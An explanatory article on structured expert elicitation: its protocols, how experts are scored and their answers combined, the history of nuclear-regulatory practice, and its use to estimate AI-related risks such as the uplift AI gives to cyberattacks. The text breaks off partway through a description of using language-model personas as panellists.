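# Structured Expert Elicitation and Its Use on AI Questions

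## What structured expert elicitation is

Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure for obtaining, checking and combining experts' judgments of uncertain quantities. Nuclear regulators, food safety agencies, health economists and conservation scientists use it when a decision depends on a number for which data are missing, sparse or contradictory. The result is usually a probability or a probability distribution, with the experts' reasons for it. In the last few years, researchers have begun to use it for questions about the capabilities and risks of artificial intelligence.

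Suppose a regulator wants to know how much a new AI system would help criminals attack a large company. Part of the answer is the chance that a criminal group could build and install working malware after tricking an employee into letting it in. Nobody has records from which to calculate that chance. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) showed cybersecurity experts hacking exercises of rising difficulty from Cybench, a standard test for language models. For each exercise, they asked how likely the group would be to succeed if that were the hardest one its model could solve. The experts started from a 25% chance of success without a model, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study. They estimated a 30–35% chance with the models of early 2025, and 40–65% with a model that could solve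 the whole test.

The difference between the 25% and the later figures is the uplift, which is how much access to an AI system raises a success rate. The malware question is a target question, a question that the exercise is designed to answer and whose true answer is unknown.

### What a poll or a single adviser leaves out

A poll would be cheaper than structured expert elicitation, but it can measure how worried people are without measuring how likely they think an event is. In *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026), International Business Times reported that 87% of respondents to a Federal Reserve survey saw AI as a significant risk to financial stability, up from 50% in the spring. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* describes the survey's aim as finding the events that would concern people most if they occurred. The 87%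 figure would be the same whether those respondents all thought an AI-driven crisis had a 2% chance of happening or a 60% chance.

Polling specialists doesn't solve this problem. In Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?*, published in October 2026, finance professors answered "agree", "disagree" or "uncertain". Steve Kaplan agreed that the money riding on AI puts the economy at risk, then added that the expected benefits made it a very good bet. His single "agree" covers both a judgment of fact and a judgment of value. In structured elicitation, experts give only judgments of fact, and the value judgments are left to decision-makers.

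A single adviser can express a judgment as a probability. The best-known one in AI is "P(doom)", which the Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) defines as the chance that AI will lead to an extinction-level event. But two people who both say 10% may have different events and dates in mind, and a listener can't tell whether either of them is good at estimating such probabilities.

Casual questions also distort the answers. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) describes asking people on his training courses for the probability that the number of Muslims in England and Wales at the 2011 census was above 8 million, and the probability that it was above 2 million. About 90 people were asked about 8 million first, and about 90 were asked about 2 million first. Those who saw the larger number first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both, an effect psychologists call anchoring.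 O'Hagan says the courses were not a random sample, but the pattern held in all ten of them with one exception. Memory distorts judgment too. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that an expert may overrate a recent, much-publicised system failure compared with duller, more common ones.

### What a protocol adds

*Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) counts an exercise as structured only if its organisers prepared and used a protocol, which is a plan for the whole exercise written beforehand. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) also calls for more than one expert, no unstructured group discussion, and questions whose answers could in principle be checked.

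In structured expert elicitation, the organisers define the questions, choose the experts on stated grounds, have them express their uncertainty in numbers, fix a rule for combining the answers and keep a record. Defining the questions can be harder than it sounds. Murray and colleagues had to discard answers from two experts who had misread the malware question, and only seven people had answered every question to begin with.

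Documentation is the weakest part of elicitation practice. Soares and colleagues cite a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, the body that assesses treatments for Britain's National Health Service. Twenty-three used some form of expert elicitation, for 173 model inputs in total, but only four appraisals gave specific detail on how the companies obtained the judgments.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, set a stricter standard. *Introduction and Overview of Structured Expert Judgement* (French, Hanea and colleagues, 2021) lists his four principles: outsiders can inspect and reproduce everything, the judgments are tested against data, the scoring gives experts no reason to misstate their opinions, and nobody ranks the experts in advance. Organisers often don't fully meet the first principle. Many experts dislike having their estimates published under their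 names, so reports commonly list the participants without showing who gave which estimate.

Expert judgment is not a substitute for measurement, even when the elicitation is structured. Hanea and colleagues would use expert judgment only where other data are insufficient or unsuitable and there is little chance of collecting more.

### Probabilities, ranges and how to score them

Experts give subjective probabilities, which are degrees of belief. An expert who says 35% for the malware question is reporting how strongly she expects the group to succeed, given all she knows. Another expert with the same evidence may reasonably say 50%.

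An analyst can check experts' beliefs against the facts by asking a series of questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. Questions used to score experts in this way are called calibration questions, or seed questions. Suppose the analyst asks an expert how many days each of ten companies took to notice an intrusion. For each company, the expert gives a lower value that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and an upper value that she thinks it has a 95% chance of falling below. These values are her 5% and 95% quantiles, and the range between them is her 90% range. For the first company, she says 10 and 40 days.

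Five of her ten ranges contain the truth. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often things turn out true. Hers is poor, because about nine of the ranges should have contained the truth. If each range had a 90% chance of containing it, independently of the others, five or fewer would do so in about one in 600 such tests. Eight or fewer would do so in about one in four, so eight hits would be only weak evidence of poor calibration. For yes-or-no events, good calibration means that about 30% of the events to which an expert gives a 30% probability happen. In Cooke's method, "calibration" is the name of a specific statistical score, which is based on a similar comparison.

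This expert is overconfident because her ranges contain the truth less often than she says they do. Such overconfidence is common. O'Hagan reports studies in which 95% ranges contained the true value perhaps as little as 65% of the time. He cautions against taking such figures at face value, because researchers may pick quantities with surprising answers to make their questions more interesting.

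The first expert could correct her overconfidence by widening her ranges, but wider ranges tell the analyst less. Suppose the analyst considers anything from 0 to 400 days possible and uses as background a flat distribution, which spreads probability evenly over that span. Its 90% range runs from 20 to 380 days. A second expert who answers "20 to 380" to ten such questions may well capture the true value in nine of them. His calibration would be excellent, but his answers would add nothing to the background. They would lack informativeness, the degree to which an expert's distribution is more concentrated than the flat background. The first expert's 30-day range is a twelfth as wide as his. An analyst wants narrow ranges that still contain the true value, and therefore has to consider both calibration and informativeness.

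### Two ways of combining answers

Experts seldom agree. Say that three of them answer the malware question with 30%, 40% and 65%.

Mathematical aggregation combines separate judgments by a formula, most often a weighted average:

P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃, where the weights add up to 1.

Weighting the experts equally gives 45%. In performance weighting, the analyst weights each expert by their score on calibration questions. If the first expert earns a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, the combined estimate falls to 39%. An expert whose ranges contained the true value on five of ten calibration questions would get little weight or none.

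French and colleagues describe several individually sensible requirements for a formula that combines experts' answers, and report that no formula can meet them all. One requirement is that the result should be the same whether the experts take in new data before or after the analyst combines their answers.

In behavioural aggregation, the experts agree on one judgment through facilitated discussion. They can share evidence and discover that they understood the question differently. But they can also defer to the most senior person, or become more certain than any of them was at the start. An average of the experts' distributions stays wide when they disagree, whereas consensus can make the group's distribution artificially narrow, as Soares and colleagues point out.

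O'Hagan asks whose belief a combined distribution represents. An average of three people's beliefs may not be what any of them believes, and a "consensus" may be a compromise that nobody quite holds. The answer depends partly on the purpose of the exercise. French and colleagues think that equal weights suit a group that must decide together and answer for the result, but that an outside decision-maker who is only taking advice need not weight the advisers equally.

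### The four main protocols

The Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation described in 1963, was designed to pool expert opinion without the pressures of a meeting. It falls between the two kinds of aggregation because anonymous experts revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's, and versions that use probabilities usually end by averaging them.

Cooke developed his classical model in the 1980s to give risk analysts an empirical test of the experts they relied on, and he described it in a 1991 book. The model combines the experts' judgments purely mathematically, with weights based on their answers to the calibration questions.

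The Sheffield framework (SHELF) grew out of work by Anthony O'Hagan and colleagues, who published a book on elicitation in 2006. Analysts use it when they need one probability distribution to represent a whole group's knowledge. It uses behavioural aggregation, in which experts give private judgments, discuss them, and then agree on what a rational, impartial observer of the discussion would believe.

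In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), which Anca Hanea and colleagues presented in 2016, experts discuss a question and then give private estimates, which are combined with a formula. Experts can take part remotely. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) gives instructions for using the protocol in conservation and natural resource management.

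Nobody knows which of the four protocols is the most accurate. A fair trial would need to assign many real experts at random to different protocols and ask them questions whose answers later became known. Hanea and colleagues knew of no comparison large enough to settle the matter.

### The steps in order

The protocols differ most in the middle of the exercise. The route as a whole is much the same:

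1. Check what data exist, then decide whether an elicitation is worth its cost and how formal it should be.
2. Appoint an analyst to design the exercise and a facilitator to run it, preferably people with no stake in the decision.
3. Choose the experts.
4. Write the target questions, and calibration questions if the experts are to face a test. Try the wording on someone who knows the subject but won't be on the panel.
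5. Choose the form in which experts will state their uncertainty, and settle how to treat quantities that depend on each other.
6. Collect the relevant evidence in a dossier and let the experts add to it.
7. Train the experts on practice questions.
8. Obtain a first estimate from each expert in private, with a rationale, meaning the written reasons for it.
9. Show the experts one another's answers or let them discuss them, and then take final judgments. Cooke's model leaves this step out.
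10. Combine the judgments and, where calibration questions exist, test the combination on them.
11. Report the questions, the methods, the individual answers and any disagreement that remains.

The time an elicitation takes varies widely. Murray and colleagues gave each hacking exercise fifteen minutes: seven and a half for reading and a first estimate, five for discussion, and two and a half for revision. At a Sheffield workshop on long-term illness among the elderly, O'Hagan spent the morning on training, a practice run and reviewing the evidence, then began eliciting estimates of the number of conditions among people over 85 at 2:15 p.m.

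### Why AI questions are hard for the method

Experts assessing AI risks often have little evidence to reason from. Engineers who assess a nuclear plant can specify most of the ways it might fail, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the same isn't true of general-purpose AI systems in open-ended settings. Some of the feared events, such as people losing control of an AI system, have never happened. Tests of AI systems can show that a capability exists, but they provide little evidence of how often criminals would use it or with what result. Jackson and colleagues regard elicitation partly as a way of making up for the limits of those tests, but they warn against relying on it too heavily. They also report that few people know both AI and the field under threat.

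*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger exercise in which nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. The experts' estimates of uplift varied far more for open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than for probabilities, and the spread grew as the tasks the AI could perform got harder. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, which they published so that other experts can pinpoint where they disagree.

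Elicitation is also slow. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and there is rarely money to bring the panel back when the evidence changes. A new AI model may be released before the study's report is finished. Estimating uplift also requires a baseline of attacks made without AI, and Jackson and colleagues expect clean examples of such attacks to become harder to find as criminals take up AI in ways that nobody records.

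Another difficulty is that the answer may never be known. The malware question concerns a group that is already inside a company and whose model can solve one particular exercise and nothing harder. Nobody will be able to tell from incident reports how often such groups succeed. Forecasts about catastrophes decades away are even harder to score, because the answer would come too late. The organisers can still test the experts on other questions, but they then have to assume that skill at those carries over to the one that matters.

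## Deciding how formal to be: nuclear practice and agency standards

An organisation that needs expert judgments can spend a few days or several years gathering them. Nuclear regulators have faced this choice since the 1970s. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed its rules after criticism of how studies of reactor accidents and of earthquakes treated experts' uncertainty.

### Reactor accidents

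Severe reactor accidents are too rare for anyone to calculate their frequency from past cases. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) completed the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the probabilities and consequences of such accidents at two commercial reactors. Its analysts traced the chains of failures that could lead to an accident, estimated the probability of each failure and combined these probabilities, a technique called probabilistic risk assessment. They relied heavily on expert judgment where failure records were missing. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary.

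The NRC returned to the subject in the 1980s with NUREG-1150, a study of five nuclear plants. *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* (Kotra, Lee et al., 1996) describes how the staff adopted a formal protocol for the parts of the analysis with little or no operating data. After two groups of outside reviewers recommended changes to the first draft, the staff made the protocol stricter and divided it into nine steps. The final report came out in 1990.

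Hora and Iman (1989) set out the principles behind the new procedure in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*. The organisers were to choose experts who disagreed with one another, train them to state probabilities and resist common biases, and document the findings completely.

Formal elicitation also breaks large questions into smaller ones (decomposition). Suppose the question is whether a containment building would burst during a meltdown. Specialists in accident physics can estimate the pressure that steam and gas would reach inside, and structural engineers can estimate the pressure the walls would withstand. An analyst then calculates the chance that the first pressure exceeds the second. No expert has to judge the whole accident, and a critic can see which estimate affects the answer most.

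For NUREG-1150, the NRC had expert panels judge some issues, but according to its records, the project's own staff served as the panel for others. Experts could remain completely anonymous. A later joint study with the European Commission examined how radioactive material spreads and settles after an accident. Its organisers expected the 16 experts to let their names be attached to their probabilities if a peer review required it.

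### Two answers for the same sites

The earthquake dispute concerned reactors east of the Rocky Mountains. Large earthquakes are rare there, and McGuire points out in *Using expert opinion for assessing seismic hazard in low-seismicity areas* that observations alone can't settle where future ones will strike or what they will be like. Experts have to judge where the sources of earthquakes lie, how often each produces one, and how shaking weakens with distance. Analysts turn these judgments into a hazard curve, which gives the expected yearly frequency of shaking above each level of strength. Engineers use the curve to decide how much shaking a plant must survive.

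In the 1980s the NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to produce such curves for 69 reactor sites. It also recommended that the nuclear industry do an independent study, and the industry's research body, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), covered 56 of the same sites. According to Kotra and colleagues, the two teams used essentially the same data but got significantly different results.

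*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the gap between the mean curves was significant at most eastern sites, but the gap between the medians was much smaller. This can happen because one extreme estimate can raise a mean far more than a median. In a made-up example, five experts estimate how many times in 100,000 years the shaking at a site would exceed a certain level, and they answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100. The median is 3 and the mean is 22. Without the fifth expert, both would be 2.5.

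The Livermore study had an expert of this kind among its five ground-motion experts, who judged how strong the shaking would be at a given distance. Analysts came to quote the study's results in two versions, with and without him. Leaving him out merely because his answer was inconvenient would have been hard to justify, but so was automatically giving him one-fifth of the weight if most of his colleagues thought his model was poor.

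Outliers only partly explained the differences between the two studies. A 1987 review attributed the differences mainly to how the teams had combined their experts' answers. The US Department of Energy (DOE 1992) also pointed to the ground-motion models, which were more numerous and varied in the Livermore study, and to how each team had elicited opinions. For its own facilities, the department decided not to use either study's mean curves and instead multiplied the more stable medians by a correction factor. Livermore questioned its experts again to improve its estimates of uncertainty.

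### The SSHAC process

Nobody managed to explain all of the differences, so the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI jointly set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), with seven members under Robert Budnitz. The committee concluded that hazard studies differed mainly because of their procedures. It thought that many of the worst pitfalls came from confusion about what the experts were supposed to be doing, and it therefore defined separate roles:

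- A proponent argues for a particular model or theory and defends it against challenge.
- An evaluator weighs all the competing models impartially, including any that he or she developed.
- An integrator turns the evaluations into a single distribution that represents the state of knowledge.

One person can hold several roles at different times. For example, an evaluator may present her own model as a proponent, provided everyone present knows she has changed roles and she returns to being impartial afterwards. The NRC's current rules, *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), add the resource expert, who presents a set of data and its limitations without arguing for any interpretation.

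The committee wanted a distribution covering the legitimate range of views in the whole technical community, with each view weighted by its credibility. It didn't expect experts to reach consensus, or any single interpretation to be correct. The NRC now calls the goal the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations. The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is its upper and lower limits.

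In the example above, the five experts would instead hear the case for the outlying fifth model, question it, and each judge how much weight it deserves. If they settled on 5% and divided the rest equally among the other four models, the mean would be about 7, compared with 22 under equal weights and 2.5 with the model left out. The evaluators may also reject a model they find indefensible, but they have to explain why in writing. NRC tells them not to keep such a model at a token weight just to appear inclusive.

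A correct but unpopular model could still get too little weight, or none. The main safeguard is a peer review panel that follows the project from beginning to end. Its members check that the evaluators considered every relevant model and justified their choices, but they don't have to agree with the result. At the end, they write a letter stating whether the team followed the process and justified its technical decisions.

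The weakness of this arrangement is that, unlike Cooke's method, it does not test judgments against data and so does not measure their accuracy. The NRC accepts that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the center, body and range, and relies instead on the process and the reviewers' endorsement. A SSHAC study can therefore show that its experts were thorough and open about their reasoning, but not that they were good at estimating probabilities.

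The NRC takes precautions against anchoring. Analysts run early calculations to find out which inputs matter most, but the guidelines suggest showing the experts only relative results, with every level of shaking divided by a reference value. An expert who knew the absolute figures might adjust her judgments, perhaps without noticing, to keep the hazard within what the plant was designed for. The guidelines also advise teams not to write up their preliminary models in detail, because people are reluctant to change something they have spent weeks documenting.

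### Four levels of study

SSHAC studies come in four levels. All require defined roles, an evaluation of the available evidence, a distribution that expresses the uncertainty, full documentation and independent peer review. The levels differ in how many people take part and how much they interact.

| Level | Who makes the judgments | Contact with outside experts | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A team of about two | Little or none; the team reviews the literature | At least two reviewers |
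| 2 | A small team | The team contacts proponents and resource experts individually | At least two reviewers, who comment on a preliminary model |
| 3 | Teams of five or more, each producing one shared model | Two workshops with outside experts, then a third on the preliminary models | Ideally five reviewers, who attend the workshops |
| 4 | Separate experts or small teams, each producing their own model, which a facilitator combines | As at Level 3 | As at Level 3 |

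Time, complexity and cost increase most between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 3 study needs a project manager working at least half-time, and the NRC suggests at least four formal working meetings besides the three workshops. Level 4 costs somewhat more than Level 3 because the facilitator has to meet each expert or team separately. The NRC has as much confidence in Level 3 as in Level 4, and Level 3 has become the usual choice for nuclear plants in the United States and several other countries. An organisation that can't afford a Level 3 study may strengthen a Level 2 study by adding a workshop or having a reviewer observe the team's meetings.

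To choose a level, the sponsor considers how dangerous the facility is, how complex and contested the science is, how closely regulators and the public are watching, and how much time and money are available. The sponsor makes the final choice because it pays for the study, but the NRC endorses consulting the regulator first. Even a flawless Level 4 study doesn't guarantee that the regulator will accept the result.

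### PEGASOS and the American reviews after Fukushima

The best-known test of Level 4, the most elaborate level, was PEGASOS, a study of Switzerland's four nuclear power plant sites. The plants' operators commissioned it, and it finished in 2004. Separate groups of experts assessed the earthquake sources, the ground motion and the soil response at each site. The hazard estimates were higher than in earlier assessments, with wide uncertainty. Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at the Gösgen plant, argued in 2005 that the procedure had let uncertainties accumulate and had overstated the hazard. Members of the original SSHAC published a defence of the method. The operators then paid for a second project, completed in 2013, to refine the results.

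Klügel worked for one of the plants that stood to pay for any strengthening, but that alone doesn't discredit his criticism. If every expert adds a margin for what they don't know and the analyst combines the margins, the final distribution may be wider than any well-informed person would accept. But the NRC warns that experts tend to make their distributions too narrow, partly because they consider only published models. Large earthquakes are so rare that decades of observation may not reveal which mistake a panel has made.

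The United States has used the process on a larger scale. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the NRC asked every operating nuclear power plant in the country to reassess its earthquake hazard, and all of them can now rely on a Level 3 study. Plants east of the Rockies could adapt a single regional study that had already described the earthquake sources for that whole part of the country.

The NRC treats any study as a reflection of what was known at the time. To check whether an old study still holds, analysts do an inexpensive Level 1 study with the latest evidence and compare the two. Depending on the result, they keep the old study, revise the outdated part or replace all of it.

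### What written standards require

Kotra and colleagues wrote their guidance for a different problem, a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. The Department of Energy had to predict how the site would behave over thousands of years. NRC staff had complained that the department relied too much on expert judgment in place of data, and other reviewers had criticised it for drawing almost entirely on its own scientists and contractors.

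The guidance gives four conditions under which an applicant should consider a formal elicitation:

- Data are not reasonably obtainable, or the analysis is impractical.
- The uncertainties are large and affect whether the site meets the safety standard.
- More than one model fits the available data.
- Someone has to judge whether a supposedly cautious assumption is cautious enough.

Any one of these is enough. But when adequate data can be obtained, the NRC doesn't accept elicitation in their place. An applicant who elicits judgments should follow nine steps, from defining the objective to documenting the results, and should disclose the experts' conflicts of interest. If new evidence could change the experts' opinions, the applicant has to re-examine the results.

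The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a white paper in 2011 that discusses good practice but does not bind the agency to it. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) issued more detailed guidance in 2014, with instructions for three methods, including the Sheffield framework. In health economics, the good-practice report by Soares and colleagues compares five protocols and leaves the choice to the organisers.

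| Document | Field | Method | Record and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotra and colleagues (1996) | Nuclear waste disposal | Nine steps; the applicant chooses how to combine judgments and gives reasons | Each expert's judgments and reasoning, with experts willing to be named |
| NRC (2018) | Earthquakes and other natural hazards | Four levels, with fixed roles | Enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the analysis; peer review throughout |
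| EPA white paper (2011) | Environmental regulation | No single protocol | Documentation and peer review recommended |
| EFSA guidance (2014) | Food and animal feed safety | Sheffield, Cooke or Delphi | A public report of the results and a fuller technical record |
| Soares and colleagues (2024) | Health care | One of five protocols, chosen to suit the decision | A protocol written before the exercise starts |

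Written records are standard across the documents, but the recommended way to combine experts' answers varies. No protocol has proved the most accurate, so an organisation can choose the method that suits it best and still truthfully claim to have followed recognised guidance. A sponsor with a stake in the result should therefore publish its choice of method before it sees any estimates.

### How formal an AI elicitation should be

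AI developers have more freedom than nuclear plant owners in how they estimate risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for them to model and estimate the most serious risks of their systems. It mentions expert interviews and panels as possible sources of information but doesn't require structured elicitation, and it allows qualitative as well as numerical estimates.

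A company could satisfy the code, then, by rating a risk "moderate" after a few conversations. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue for a more demanding standard. They point out that the leading companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, not for the harm it is likely to cause. The US aviation regulator, by contrast, requires that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A similar limit for AI would require numerical estimates of risk, some of which would have to come from experts. Their proposed method, designed for the main risks in the EU code, combines elicited estimates of how often an attack is tried, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows.

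The NRC's criteria suggest that the most serious AI questions deserve something close to Level 3. An AI system that could help someone make a biological weapon might cause more deaths than a reactor accident, specialists disagree about how much it would help, and the public is paying attention. The AI elicitations described so far are much smaller, and by nuclear standards an exercise with nine experts would be weak support for a decision to release a dangerous model.

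Time is the main obstacle to a larger study, because new models appear so often. The American earthquake studies suggest a way around this. Several companies and a regulator could pay for one thorough study of, say, AI-assisted cybercrime, covering the attackers, their targets and the damage they do without AI. For each new model, a small team would then estimate only what that model changes and check that the shared study was still current. The shared study would need replacing much more often than its earthquake equivalent, because criminals' habits change far faster than a region's geology.

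Formality can also vary within a single study, as it did in NUREG-1150. For a cyberattack, a small team might estimate the success rate of fraudulent emails from existing experiments. A full panel would be more useful for estimating how many criminal groups would take up a new AI tool, which is much harder. An AI company's panel shouldn't consist only of its own staff and contractors. The Department of Energy lost credibility over Yucca Mountain by relying on such a panel, and a company judging whether its own product is safe to sell has at least as strong an interest in the answer.

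## Choosing who answers: experts, forecasters and language models

Two qualified panels can give quite different answers to the same question. In the malware study, two panels of experts answered the same questions, starting from the same baseline. Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz, of the German security research centre CISPA, compared the panels' estimates in *Scalable Delphi* and found an average gap of 16.6 percentage points, with one panel consistently lower. The panels were so small that chance could explain much of the gap, but a reader who saw only one panel's figures would not have known about it.

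### What counts as expertise

Most organisers define experts by their jobs and publications. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a Delphi study in which 272 people rated 24 risks from MIT's AI Risk Repository. Participants in this study, the MIT Delphi, needed two years in a relevant role or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk.

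Such rules keep out people who know nothing about the subject, but they don't identify the best judges. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would answer questions. The experts largely agreed on who would do best, but their rankings predicted actual scores poorly. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* found no link between accuracy and education, publications or experience, though people who were good with numbers did moderately better.

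Junior people are sometimes the best calibrated. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 calibration questions, and only two, both surgeons in training, were well calibrated. Practical experience can also make up for a lack of credentials. In *A novel approach for evaluating contact patterns and risk mitigation strategies*, a COVID-19 study, English primary school teachers with little briefing and no workshop did as well on calibration questions as many professional panels. Someone who negotiates with ransomware gangs may likewise judge ransom payments better than a professor of machine learning.

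Organisers can also test for knowledge directly. Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity specialist twelve probabilities to review, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. They tried this with only one person, but other organisers could easily copy the test.

### How many people

The usual advice is to have between six and twelve experts. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* traces these numbers to a group of practitioners, who thought that a panel of fewer than six would invite doubts about the result and felt that the benefit of adding people began to drop off after twelve. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model* describes a study of an oyster parasite in which the organisers split 18 experts into two groups because they believed that discussion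 works best with fewer than ten people.

Arithmetic gives the advice some support. Suppose that every expert's error has the same variance σ², and that the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. The error of the equally weighted average of n experts then has variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If the correlation between experts' errors (ρ) is 0.3, averaging six experts' estimates gives a typical error about 35% smaller than a single expert's. The reduction is 40% with twelve experts and 44% with 58. Adding more experts can't raise it above 45%, because averaging doesn't remove errors they all share. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a study of 58 participants in eight groups of five to nine. The pooled judgments of all 58 were only as good as those of the average group.

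Larger panels are useful when an exercise covers many subjects. The MIT Delphi had 272 members, but only 34 to 163 of them rated any one risk.

### Who accepts the invitation

Asking experts to nominate colleagues may produce a panel of people who think alike, while an open call tends to attract people with strong feelings about the subject. The MIT Delphi used both methods, along with a database of potential experts and outreach through professional networks. Its organisers could track responses only from the database and the nominations, through which they invited 826 people. Of these, 163 completed the survey. The other hundred or so panellists apparently volunteered through a public form or came through the networks.

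Invitations from SaferAI, the organisation behind the cybersecurity elicitations described earlier, had about the same acceptance rate. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the larger exercise, and nine joined.

In both cases, about four out of five people invited did not take part, and nobody knows what they would have answered. Suppose half the specialists in a field put a risk at 5% and the other half at 25%, for an average of 15%. If 27% of the more worried half accept the invitation but only 13% of the other half do, the panel's average will be 18.5%. The overall acceptance rate would be 20%, so the organisers would see nothing unusual.

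Workload also affects who accepts. SaferAI's method can take an expert up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model. A fee helps people whose employers won't give them the time, and it should not depend on their answers. The MIT Delphi listed many of its panellists as co-authors, which costs nothing but probably appeals more to academics than to people who run security teams.

### Specialists who rate their own risks

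Panellists in the MIT Delphi estimated severity only for risks they said they knew about. This avoids uninformed guesses but may also push the estimates up. Few people devote a career to a risk they consider trivial, specialists can easily picture how the risk they study could lead to disaster, and their funding may depend on others taking it seriously. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panellists may have been especially concerned about their own areas.

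The ranking of the 24 risks is also less reliable, because a different group judged each one. If specialists in bioweapons are more alarmist than specialists in privacy, bioweapons will rank higher even when the two risks are equally severe.

Specialists can also be too optimistic. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers estimated the probability that others could repeat published laboratory results. They gave a probability of at least 75% in 63% of their forecasts for studies in their own specialty and in 51% of their forecasts for other studies. Their forecasts within their specialty were also slightly less accurate, though that difference may be due to chance.

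Organisers could find out which way a panel leans by having people from neighbouring specialties rate the same risks and publishing both sets of ratings side by side.

### Conflicts of interest and anonymity

Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the MIT Delphi and reviewed its design. The researchers state that the bank had no influence on the data or the analysis. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, two of the bank's employees were also on the panel. Two people out of 272 can't change the results much, and even if both had rated the risk that only 34 people rated, they would have had 6% of the weight.

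Small panels are more vulnerable, because one employee of an AI company on a panel of nine has 11% of the weight and may also sway the others in discussion. But excluding everyone with a stake would remove many of the people who know how the newest systems behave, as well as the campaigners who have thought hardest about what could go wrong. A better rule is to disclose all such interests and prevent any one employer or camp from dominating. However, anyone who knows the answers to the calibration questions has to stay off the panel. The organisers of the oyster study excluded two international experts who had helped to write those questions.

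Anonymity makes it easier for employees to contradict their employers, but it prevents readers from checking whether colleagues answered alike. Organisers can get most of the benefits of both anonymity and disclosure by publishing each set of answers with the respondent's type of employer but no name.

### Correcting an unbalanced panel

Quotas work best if organisers set them before sending invitations. For example, organisers might cap AI company staff at a quarter of the panel and reserve places for known sceptics of the risk being assessed.

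Reweighting the answers afterwards can help. In the MIT Delphi, 79% of the panellists came from Europe or North America. To give the rest of the world half the total weight, an analyst would multiply the weight of each European or North American answer by 0.63 and the weight of every other answer by 2.4. Fewer than 60 people would then determine half the result. If worried people were more likely to accept the invitation in every region, reweighting by region would not reduce that bias. Asking everyone who declines for a single estimate of the main risk would reveal more about it.

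Organisers can also put the same questions to a comparison group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for their record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

Studies that survey both experts and forecasters should report each group's results separately. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* drew on 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. A simple average of all 68 would give the specialists about two-thirds of the weight only because more of them took part.

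### Adding superforecasters

Superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities, which many specialists are not. Saeri and colleagues note that in research on long-range forecasting, specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters did. SaferAI took its estimates from experts on cyberattacks but had superforecasters lead their discussion and question their reasoning.

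Replacing the specialists altogether is harder to justify. Superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on questions about public events that resolved within months or a few years. Judging whether a model that can solve a certain hacking exercise would help a gang evade a company's defences requires technical knowledge that is hard to pick up from the news. Participants in the workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues thought good generalists could compete with specialists on some estimates, but left open whether this extends to such technical questions. A good general record also doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts about AI. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

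### Language models as panellists

Language models are far cheaper than either group. In the Scalable Delphi procedure, Lorenz and Fritz give one model five personas, which are written descriptions of imaginary experts. The cybersecurity panel consists of a defence specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, an intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The steps follow an ordinary Delphi study:

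1. Each persona receives the question and the evidence, and independently gives an estimate, a plausible range and a rationale.
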